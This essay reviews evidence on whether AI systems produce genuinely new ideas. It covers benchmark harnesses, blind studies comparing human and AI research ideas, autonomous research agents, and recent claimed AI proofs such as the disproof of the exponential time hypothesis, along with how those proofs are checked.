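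François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that any customer can use. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rejects software built for the benchmark or containing knowledge about it. By that standard, the adapter is a fair test of what Astra can do, since it supplies memory but no knowledge of the rules. People who play the games can also remember their reasoning between moves. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing models from different companies because it tests them all under the same conditions. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as some reports did, mixes an improvement in the model with an improvement in its memory.

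ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down a game's rules in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan, which is much closer to finding a law than what the orbit model did. The best score under the Standard harness rose from below 1% in March to more than 60% in September, so the March scores did not show that language models cannot learn unfamiliar rules.

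But the games are new only in a limited sense. Their designers built them from basic ideas such as objects, numbers and simple geometry, and the general format had been public for months before Astra appeared. Each game also gives feedback as soon as the player acts. A physicist looking for a new theory may have to invent the basic ideas and work without such quick feedback.

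## Experiments comparing the ideas of people and machines

Research proposals have no test of quality as definite as the result of a game or the output of a proof checker. So experimenters comparing the ideas of people and machines have to decide what makes an idea good and who should judge it.

### What counts as creative

Scholars have proposed more than 100 definitions of creativity, according to *Creativity in AI* (Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, 2024). The most widely used one requires an idea to be new and valuable, which excludes a string of random letters that is new but useless. The philosopher Margaret Boden added that the idea should also be surprising, which excludes a useful but routine calculation. These three criteria resemble the United States Patent Office's test that an invention be new, useful and non-obvious.

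Boden also distinguishes three ways of being creative: combining familiar ideas, exploring what a field's existing rules allow, and transforming the rules themselves. Ismayilzada and colleagues describe a similar scheme from Demis Hassabis, with examples from chess. A player might combine known strategies or find a move unrelated to any existing one, but inventing chess was a different kind of creative act. General relativity was a transformation in Boden's sense, the kind of creativity that Zahavy says language models lack.

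A program can estimate how new a text is by converting it into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two texts with embeddings $u$ and $v$ is then

$$1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|},$$

which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. This measures difference, not worth, so most experiments also ask people for ratings. Non-experts are poor judges. They often disagree with one another, and even when they agree, their ratings don't match those of experts.

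Experts may fail to see the merit of an idea that goes well beyond their own, just as the world recognised the value of Van Gogh's paintings only long after his death. Their ratings are therefore better at showing that a machine has reached their level than at showing how far it has passed them.

### Research ideas judged blind

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran the first large comparison of this kind. They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, to write one proposal each within ten days. All the proposals were for new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet read related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic and ranked them by comparing them in pairs. A member of the study team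 chose a third group of proposals by hand from the same system's ideas.

The team used a language model to rewrite everything in one style, and in a small test experts could then do no better than chance at telling which proposals came from people. Next, 79 experts wrote 298 blind reviews, with these average scores out of 10:

| Score | People's ideas | AI's ideas | AI's ideas, chosen by a person |
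|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Only the advantage in novelty held up for both groups of AI ideas in every statistical test. Of the 49 experts who wrote the human ideas, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The experiment therefore compares the machine's selected ideas with fairly ordinary ideas from experts.

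The reviewers did not agree much either. Si and colleagues split them into two halves and tested whether one half's scores could identify the ideas that the other half had put in the top or bottom quarter. The scores did so 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 71.9% for reviews of finished papers at a major AI conference. Language models did no better than the human reviewers, with the best reaching 53.3%. The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10), so they seem to have rewarded ideas that sounded promising without much regard for whether they would work.

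### The same ideas after execution

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. Each researcher chose topics, and the team then assigned them an idea at random without revealing its source. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the AI system. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running experiments and writing a short paper. They could adjust details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. A new panel of 58 experts then reviewed the results blind.

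| Score | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | AI's ideas, before | AI's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than people's on every measure before the projects were carried out and lower on every measure afterwards. When each project is counted once, the final differences are small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that the scores of the AI's ideas fell more than those of people's ideas is much stronger, because that comparison tracks the same ideas across both reviews and is significant on all four measures.

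Some AI proposals had impressed reviewers with plans that were hard to carry out. "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" proposed having native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, which a reviewer had singled out as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money. But only six ideas lost a human evaluation in this way, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. More of the fall in scores probably came from problems reviewers could now see, such as weak results, missing comparisons and high running costs.

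The fall in novelty scores is the strangest result, since the proposed methods had not changed. The second panel may have been harsher on AI ideas for reasons unrelated to their originality, or the proposals may have seemed more original than they were. Either way, an idea's scores as a proposal predicted little about its scores after execution. Among AI ideas, excitement scores before and after execution were negatively correlated (−0.32).

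Si and colleagues tested only prompting methods, which are quick to try. Their system was built on a model from 2024, and a repeat with current models could turn out differently. The people who carried out the AI's ideas spent an average of about 19 fewer hours on them than those who carried out human ideas. But reviewers gave both groups nearly the same marks for code quality and faithfulness to the original plan, so unequal effort probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

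### Theories tested against data

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by asking for ideas that make predictions. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) asked 13 professors, 60 doctoral students and 25 versions of language models for such ideas about why some academic papers discuss racial inequality and others gender inequality. The contributors could use 13 facts about each paper, such as its field, the number of authors and the estimated share of women among them.

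Each contributor chose the five facts that would best predict the topic, said whether each made it more or less likely, and wrote a theory to explain the choices. They also chose three of the 78 possible pairs of facts whose combined effect would matter most. The researchers compared these choices with patterns that a machine-learning analysis had found in tens of thousands of papers. For single facts, the score works out as

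$$\frac{\text{right facts with the right direction} - \text{right facts with the wrong direction}}{5}.$$

Someone who picked three of the right facts but reversed one of them would score $(2-1)/5 = 0.2$. Pairs are scored the same way, but with a divisor of three. Random choices score zero on average.

| Prediction | Professors | Doctoral students | Topic experts | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
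| Race, single facts | 0.415 | 0.410 | 0.412 | 0.416 |
| Gender, single facts | 0.585 | 0.577 | 0.565 | 0.624 |
| Race, pairs | 0.205 | 0.111 | 0.196 | 0.400 |
| Gender, pairs | 0.051 | −0.017 | 0.118 | −0.013 |

The topic experts are the 17 professors and students who had published on inequality. Li and colleagues raise the possibility that AI trained on human knowledge will level off near the best human experts. The AI systems scored twice as high as the topic experts on racial pairs, so the results do not show a ceiling at the experts' average. The topic experts scored higher on gender pairs, though that difference could be due to chance. But these are group averages, and one round of testing cannot show whether progress is levelling off. To find out, researchers would have to give the same task to successive generations of models and compare them with the best individual experts.

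People and machines also made some of the same mistakes. The share of women among a paper's authors was one of the best predictors of whether it discussed race, but only 18 of the 98 contributors chose it. Many expected women authors and publication in a social science journal to reinforce each other's effects, but the combination had the opposite effect. Everyone who chose this pair for the gender task got the direction wrong. The AI systems may have learned these expectations from human writing, although the expectations could also come from reasoning that anyone would find natural.

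Two professors and a language model then rated the theories without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI systems' theories, which were more than twice as long and had more steps and hidden causes. The language model gave higher ratings to theories with more causal steps, but their authors' predictions were no more accurate, so complicated theories evidently looked better than they were. The ratings still have some value, because the AI systems predicted better than people on two of the four tasks.

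Contributors could revise their theories after seeing the real patterns. The AI systems changed theirs more than people did, but by about the same amount whether their predictions had been good or bad, while people changed theirs more when they had been more wrong. A system that revises its explanation regardless of the size of its error may be open-minded, or it may just be producing a new answer to a longer prompt.

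The patterns are correlations, so a theory could predict them and still be wrong about the causes. People also spent less than three hours on the task on average and were not paid for accuracy. The experiment tests how well contributors choose from a fixed list of thirteen facts, so a social scientist would have received no credit for proposing another.

### Good ideas that resemble one another

People did better as a group than their individual scores suggest. When Li and colleagues averaged the choices within each group, the human score for single facts about race rose from 0.41 to 0.58, while the AI score rose only from 0.42 to 0.48. People's mistakes were more varied, so they cancelled out. Their written theories were also more varied. On average, they were about 2.4 times as far from their group's centre as the AI systems' theories were. This comparison is somewhat unfair to machines,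 because 14 of the 25 systems were versions of Claude or ChatGPT, whereas the people came from many universities and disciplines. But it is realistic for a world in which most researchers consult the same few models.

Si and colleagues found the same problem within a single system. Of the 4,000 ideas it generated on each topic, only about 200 were distinct, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and asked the model not to repeat them. The study didn't ask any person for 4,000 ideas. A person would surely start repeating herself too, but a research community gets around this by having many people.

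In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) examined how models' ideas resemble one another. They took 11,683 published papers and identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired each one. They then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those works and asked each model to propose a new idea based on them. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, classified each human and machine idea by the reason for pursuing it and the method it used.

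Depending on the model, 47% to 64% of the models' ideas aimed to connect separate bodies of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Between 23% and 39% mainly merged existing approaches, compared with 5% of the human ideas. Human papers more often explained a puzzle, measured something or exposed a failure. In Boden's terms, the models relied heavily on combining existing ideas. Combining can still produce important work, such as the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which also brought distant fields together.

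The instructions may account for part of this difference. The prompt told models to look for gaps across a set of papers, which would encourage them to connect those papers, while the human researchers received no such prompt. Chen and colleagues also compared each model with thousands of research teams, whose ideas had all passed peer review. A single scientist might have habits as narrow as a model's.

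Using AI can also make people's own work more alike. Li's team cites a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, in which help from AI made individual stories more creative but the stories as a group less varied. The team also cites *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of uniformity in language models' answers to open-ended requests. If later models train on these answers, their output could become even less varied.

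A machine can be better than the average person and still contribute less than a crowd. Suppose a problem has 2,000 possible solutions. Twenty are brilliant and score 10, another twenty are good and score 7, and the rest score 5. A machine always proposes one of the good ones. Each of 1,000 people proposes a solution at random, so the average human score is about 5, and the machine beats 98% of them.

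Now let the machine make 1,000 proposals as well. They contain at most 20 different solutions, none of them brilliant. The expected number of different solutions from the people is

$$2000\left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2000}\right)^{1000}\right] \approx 787,$$

including about eight of the brilliant ones. Real people influence one another and would cover less ground than this. Someone also has to test the 787 solutions to find the eight. If testing is impossible and there is room for only one attempt, the machine's proposal is the better choice. Variety is worth most where a good verifier can pick out the rare successes, and the machine would benefit from it there too.

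### Whole research projects

Some AI systems now run experiments and write papers as well as propose ideas. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports that reviewers for an AI conference accepted three of four papers by a system called Carl. People had contributed to the papers in varying degrees, and the reviewers did not know that an AI system had written them. But acceptance is weak evidence of quality. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees assess the same papers, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if they were reviewed again. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

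Other experiments give agents a number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several in which agents reportedly beat people. One, by Wen and colleagues, concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Agents working in parallel looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and they scored higher than people did, though the human comparison was limited. Such results show that agents can search well once somebody has chosen the problem and the measure of success, choices that are often the hardest parts of research.

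To test those parts, Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. The answers were not on the web, and the submissions' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, agreed to grade the results. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for calls to the model, and further credit for experiments. It did all the engineering without help. The graders gave one of the agent's papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

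The agents began with ideas close to the original authors' ideas, but tested them on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and treated these as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of review. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research, and left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. In a repeat of one project, GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same failings with different software.

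The graders knew that a machine had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach, though the faults they described were basic. Two projects are also a very small sample. The largest gap in the design is that no other people attempted the questions under the same conditions, and a human team with six days might have had its paper rejected too. But both agents stopped with hours to spare, even though their own reviewers had turned down their papers, so lack of time was not their main problem.

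## What AI systems have discovered in mathematics and science

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up on open-ended research questions before using up their time and money. AI systems have done far better in mathematics, where a proof checker can determine whether a proof is correct. Since September 2026, their developers have claimed solutions to some of the best-known open problems. Judging such a claim requires knowing who chose the problem, how much the system did alone, who checked the answer, and whether published methods were enough to solve it.

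### Erdős problems and FrontierMath

Thomas Bloom pointed out that the ten Erdős solutions an OpenAI executive credited to GPT-5 in October 2025 were already in the literature. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, "open" on Bloom's website meant only that he did not know of a solution. The search was still useful because GPT-5 found papers that Bloom, who kept the list of problems, had missed.

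No earlier paper contained the unit-distance disproof of May 2026. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, its tools were familiar, and only their use in this part of geometry seems to have been new. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, said the model had not invented anything fundamentally new and "just executed like an amazing mathematician". Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician at Harvard, thinks people had made little progress mainly because they believed the conjecture. If she is right, mathematicians had the ability to find a counterexample but were trying to prove the conjecture instead.

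Scores on problems with known answers are a poor guide to how well AI systems solve open problems. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, whose writers know the answers but have not published them. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the one that no AI system had solved before. Yet Astra settled only two of Epoch's 68 open Erdős problems. Nobody had solved these problems despite trying, whereas the Tier 4 problems all had known solutions. The Erdős test also had a small computing budget, far below what companies spend when they want a result.

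### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in a finite time, meaning that its speed becomes infinite at some point. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that such a flow can break down. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 agents did the work under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, using a model that was not available to the public, and that the proof-checking program Lean accepted the proof. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a millennium prize math problem* reports that the flow they found breaks down while a smooth external force acts on it, and that the agents ran for 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent.

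People may have supplied the approach as well as the problem. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took on the problem after learning of a method that he and his colleague Levent Alpöge had been using on a related one, Scientific American reports. OpenAI denies this. The dispute matters a good deal for judging what the agents achieved, because choosing a promising approach is often the hardest part of a proof, but it doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

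On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow counted solutions to 372 major open problems. He wrote in *Open No More* (2026) that, if the proofs held up, his field had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades. One manuscript claims a new method for multiplying two tables of numbers, each with $n$ rows and $n$ columns. The school method takes about $n^3$ multiplications, and the claimed method takes little more than $n^{2.25}$.

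Fortnow added that the model had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received. If the 372 solutions all came from that list, the list had more than 3,700 problems. That is still a remarkable record, but the model's failures are as informative about its limits as its successes. OpenAI's own panel of mathematical advisers has asked companies to publish how they select problems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

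### The exponential time hypothesis

The claim that bears most directly on the limits of all minds came three weeks later and concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has $n$ switches and a list of rules, each involving at most three switches. For example, a rule might require at least one of these: switch 4 is off, switch 7 is on, or switch 9 is on. The task is to find out whether some setting of the switches obeys every rule. There are $2^n$ settings, or about $10^{30}$ for 100 switches. The best earlier methods took roughly $1.31^n$ steps, which is far fewer than trying every setting, but each extra switch still multiplied the work by about 1.31.

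In 1999 the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no method can avoid this kind of growth. Their exponential time hypothesis states that there is some constant $\delta > 0$ for which every algorithm needs at least

$$2^{\delta n}$$

steps in the worst case. "Every algorithm" includes the ones nobody has thought of yet, and it makes no difference whether a person or a machine carries out the steps.

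Nobody had proved the hypothesis, but researchers used it to derive limits on how fast many other problems can be solved. Suppose someone wants to find $k$ guests who all know one another at a party of $n$ people. Trying every group takes about $n^k$ steps. If the hypothesis is true, no method does essentially better for every size of group, as Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. Anthropic estimated that more than 800 papers had relied on the hypothesis, according to Interia GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę*.

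On 26 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved it. Anthropic announced nearly the same result a few hours later. For $n$ switches and $m$ rules, OpenAI's algorithm counts all the settings that obey the rules in time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{O\left(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The first factor hardly matters. In the second, $n$ is multiplied by $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, which is about 0.71 for a million switches, 0.50 for $10^{32}$ and 0.33 for $10^{126}$. This multiplier falls extremely slowly, but it eventually drops below any fixed $\delta$, even when multiplied by a constant, so if the algorithm works as claimed, the hypothesis is false.

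### How the algorithm works

It is easy to count the settings that obey a puzzle's rules if its switches split into two groups that share no rules, because one can count each group separately and multiply. Hard puzzles do not split this way, but OpenAI's paper describes a way around the problem. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the method with three switches and two rules: "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight possible settings obey both rules.

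Write $x_i = 1$ if switch $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. A rule of the form "$a$ or $b$" then has the score $1-(1-a)(1-b)$, which is 1 when the setting obeys the rule and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the two scores and adding up the results over all eight settings gives 5. Now replace $x_2$ in the second rule by the blend $(1-T)x_2 + Tx_3$. The total becomes

$$H(T) = 5 - 2T.$$

At $T = 0$ this is the original puzzle. At $T = 1$ the second rule involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two independent parts. Switches 1 and 2 have three good settings and switch 3 has one, so the total is $3 \times 1 = 3$. The line has a slope of −2, so the answer at $T = 0$ is $3 + 2 = 5$.

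In a large puzzle, $H(T)$ is a curve of high degree. The algorithm calculates its value, slope and higher rates of change at several points where the puzzle nearly splits into separate groups, then works back to $T = 0$. Some connections between groups remain, so the rules may still use a few totals, such as how many switches in another group are on. The algorithm goes through every combination of those totals. Smaller groups need more totals, and fewer points require more rates of change. The difficult part of the proof is a design that limits all this work at once. OpenAI's strongest bound comes from a different method, described in an appendix, that combines small tables of numbers along a network.

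The proof combines several old techniques in a way that nobody had found in 27 years. Counting with polynomials goes back decades, and the step that turns a puzzle with many rules into many puzzles with few rules comes from Impagliazzo and Paturi's own work with Francis Zane.

### What the checks cover

OpenAI says its model found the proof against the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October and that Lean accepted a version the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. That version gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper but still contradicts the hypothesis. Anthropic gives the same discovery date for its own proof, which it also checked in Lean.

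Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the formal statement means what its writers intended. If the formal definition of "one step" accidentally let an algorithm write down an answer of any length at once, a proof about the number of steps could be flawless without applying to real computers. This is one way that the false positives in Avestimehr and colleagues' model could pass a perfect proof checker. Fortnow points out in *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that running times are particularly awkward to formalise. A computer can clearly combine strings of bits quickly with a few simple operations, but proving this in Lean for a basic model of a computer is very complicated.

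People therefore have to read the proofs too. Impagliazzo and Paturi are leading an examination with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years. OpenAI chose the three reviewers, although a day earlier its advisers had recommended that companies not pick people for early access. The reviewers wrote that their participation was not a certification and asked for all the raw data, which OpenAI agreed to publish. In early December, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* described the examination as still under way, with no verdict.

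Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each wrote a simpler proof within days, and a 25 November preprint by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass gives another argument against the hypothesis. Fortnow had not checked the original proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. The case against the hypothesis looks strong because an error in one of these papers would not necessarily affect the others. But they are not fully independent, since the simpler proofs came after the companies' papers.

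### A limit that people had assumed

If the disproof stands, experts had mistaken the limits of known algorithms for a limit on all computation. The belief was never unanimous, since Williams doubted the hypothesis. But researchers who accepted it had good reason not to look for faster algorithms, much as geometers who believed Erdős's conjecture had good reason not to look for counterexamples. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. He expects language models to find more easy solutions to such problems.

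The new algorithm does not threaten Gödel's and Turing's theorems, because they are proven. A slightly weaker limit on 3-SAT also still stands. In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt in effect proposed that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$, for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithm is nowhere near that fast. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many results that depended on the exponential time hypothesis also follow from Stearns and Hunt's hypothesis, with a tiny loss in the exponent. For example, one version of 3-SAT, in which the connections between switches and rules can be drawn on paper without crossing, was thought to need about $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps. Under Stearns and Hunt's hypothesis it still needs more than $2^{n^{0.49}}$.

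This is less drastic than some first reactions suggested. NDTV reported that Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, said around 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look. But the older hypothesis is also unproved, so the same thing could happen to it.

The disproof also leaves every practical limit where it was. OpenAI's paper does not give the constant $C$ that the $O$ in the exponent hides, so Dias and Lima calculated how many switches a puzzle would need before the bound beat trying every setting:

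| Constant $C$ | Any puzzle | Puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10^{32}$ | 55 |
| 3 | $10^{126}$ | 8,100 |
| 10 | $10^{3517}$ | $10^{43}$ |

Dias and Lima worked through the appendix to find the constant that the proof supports, even for puzzles with few rules per switch. With that constant, the algorithm is guaranteed to beat trying every setting only when the number of switches and rules takes a billion binary digits to write down. Anthropic's method is not much more practical. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that the whole family of algorithms it belongs to gains nothing below about $2^{6000}$ switches, which is far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

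Better versions may follow, as they often do after a first breakthrough. For now, the result changes what people know about the limits of computation but doesn't let anyone compute anything faster. It also doesn't help with many other hard problems. The best methods for finding the shortest route through $n$ cities still take about $2^n$ steps, because translating the cities into switches produces far too many of them.

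### The Riemann hypothesis and a new limit

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, by then a researcher at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He chose the problem and worked on it with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by TheZvi, reproduces a letter in which Alpöge writes that he guided them to the right setting and that Claude far outpaced him towards the end.

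Mathematicians had already proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for number systems built from polynomials. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, uses derivatives to count how many times an expression vanishes at the same point, but there is no obvious way to take the derivative of a whole number. Claude suggested a substitute that uses a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. The chain has $\sqrt{X}$ links for a sum of $X$ terms, or a thousand links for a million terms.

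Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Someone reading one line a second for 16 hours a day would need about 295 days to finish it. A day after the release, Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which develop Lean and its main library, said they had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who "Debunked" The Claude-Alpöge Riemann*. Singal also describes a sceptic who claimed to have found a fatal flaw, but the experts who checked the code did not accept her objection. Academic review was still under way on 27 November, according to The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026).

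Three days after Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a proof of a new limit on computation. The determinant and the permanent of a table of numbers are nearly the same sum. For a table with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. There are fast ways to calculate determinants of large tables, but nobody has found one for permanents. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no fast method using only arithmetic operations exists for permanents. Three separately written checking programs accepted Anthropic's proof of the conjecture, but nobody has documented a full human review, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. Within a month, AI systems had apparently removed one supposed limit on all computation and established another, which would apply to machines as much as people.

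### New concepts or wide search

Much of this record looks like a very wide search. GPT-5 searched old papers, the unit-distance model applied known tools where they had not been used before, and OpenAI ran thousands of agents on Navier–Stokes. For another of its proofs, OpenAI told the model to divide the work among up to 64 agents at once. When a proof checker is used to select which attempts to keep, this process fits Sutton's account of discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention.

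Some of the later proofs are harder to describe this way. On 6 November the company Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. David Turturean, a researcher there, built the system around an unreleased Anthropic model, gave it the problem and checked the results. The system found a complete proof on the third day. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* explains that the proof builds on earlier work by several mathematicians, but its central step is a new inequality. The formal proof passed Lean's checks, but the paper had not been peer reviewed.

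A new inequality is a smaller advance than a new framework like calculus, but several of the November results suggest something broader. They share an approach based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers in any number of dimensions. Root.cz takes this as evidence that AI systems are now producing general tools as well as solving single problems. Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt a proof that P ≠ NP might not be far off. Roughly, P ≠ NP means that some problems can't be solved efficiently even though their answers are easy to check.

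Experts will probably not agree on when combining known ideas counts as invention. Gasarch joked in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that AI, unlike most mathematicians, merely combines known ideas and writes them up badly. The joke works because most good mathematics also combines known ideas. It may be more useful to ask whether other people can use an idea for problems it was not designed for. Alpöge's timeline of his work on the Riemann hypothesis begins with a result related to Stepanov's method that OpenAI had announced on 6 October. If that result gave him one of the ideas he needed, an idea from an AI system helped solve a much more famous problem within six weeks.

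None of these cases shows a system choosing an important question for itself. Erdős, the Clay Institute, Riemann and Valiant supplied the questions, and each came with an exact statement of what would count as an answer. Shalyt and colleagues describe the hard part of a new physical theory as deciding which strange idea deserves years of work, and most of that difficulty is gone when a conjecture is already famous.

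### Natural science and the pace of the laboratory

No software can check claims about nature the way Lean checks proofs. AlphaFold came closest to having such a check. In a 2020 competition, entrants predicted the shapes of proteins that laboratories had measured but not yet published, and the organisers compared the predictions with the measurements. AlphaFold's predictions were often about as accurate as the experiments. It had learned from well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had determined over half a century, and it has since predicted more than 200 million. It predicted structures much faster than any laboratory could measure them, but it depended on laboratories for both its training examples and its test. It did not produce a new theory of how proteins fold.

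In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, in a search that used about 950 agents but had no such test. The New York Times reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the agents may have rediscovered something people had already told a model. The enzymes' function is also still unknown. More agents could suggest functions in an afternoon, but somebody would have to test the suggestions on real enzymes.

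Fundamental physics has an even harder problem, because experiments that could test its boldest theories may be impossible to build. In *First Concrete Evidence for String Theory*, a post on his blog Not Even Wrong, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit mocks string theorists for using Claude to announce, yet again, the first concrete evidence for their theory of quantum gravity. Woit has criticized string theory for decades, and his mockery doesn't refute their argument. But making it easier to produce arguments for a theory doesn't make the theory easier to test, so even if Claude's mathematics were entirely right, we still wouldn't know whether the theory describes the world.

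OpenAI's October release also included a claimed proof that certain quantum field theories exist in four dimensions, including the one that describes the force between quarks. This is a mathematical question about physics, so a proof can settle it without an experiment. A group led by the physicist David Gross is reviewing the proof, and OpenAI left it to the group to release the full text.

Human checking is slow even in mathematics. The proof checker Lean accepted a version of OpenAI's disproof of the exponential time hypothesis a day after the model found it. A three-person team then spent ten days making the proof more readable, and nearly seven weeks after the discovery the reviewers had not reported an outcome. Reviewers cannot work as fast as AI produces new results. Thore Husfeldt of the IT University of Copenhagen said that these results wipe out many people's research projects every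 week or two, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz*.

### Proofs that people can check but not follow

Long before language models existed, computers produced results that nobody could read in full. In 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden. Anybody could add up its length, but showing that no shorter route exists took the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on a single machine. People accept the answer because they understand the method, even though nobody has followed every step.

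The new proofs are different because people may not understand the method either. Gasarch writes that most, and perhaps all, of OpenAI's manuscripts were hard for even experts to read. Impagliazzo told AFP, in an interview that The Standard published, that he would have much preferred a person to disprove his hypothesis. He said that a human mathematician also shares the thinking that led to a solution, and that this thinking is often more valuable than the solution.

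Fortnow's experience suggests that the gap is partly an old one. In 1985 his adviser, Michael Sipser, gave him an early manuscript of a difficult proof. He spent many hours on it until he felt he had checked every step, but when Sipser asked him for the intuition behind it, he had none. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), he adds that he never fully understood several famous human proofs and accepted them on trust. Better versions of some proofs appeared years later, and he expects the same for machin​e proofs. This has already begun. O'Donnell's simpler version of the disproof appeared within days, and Fortnow found that Claude writes clearer explanations than OpenAI's model.

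So far, human comprehension has mostly affected what people gain from the results. A model can use a theorem that nobody understands, and build further theorems on it, as long as Lean has verified the proof. The grandmasters who learned new ideas from AlphaZero needed researchers to extract and explain them first, but AlphaZero played just as well before anyone had done so.

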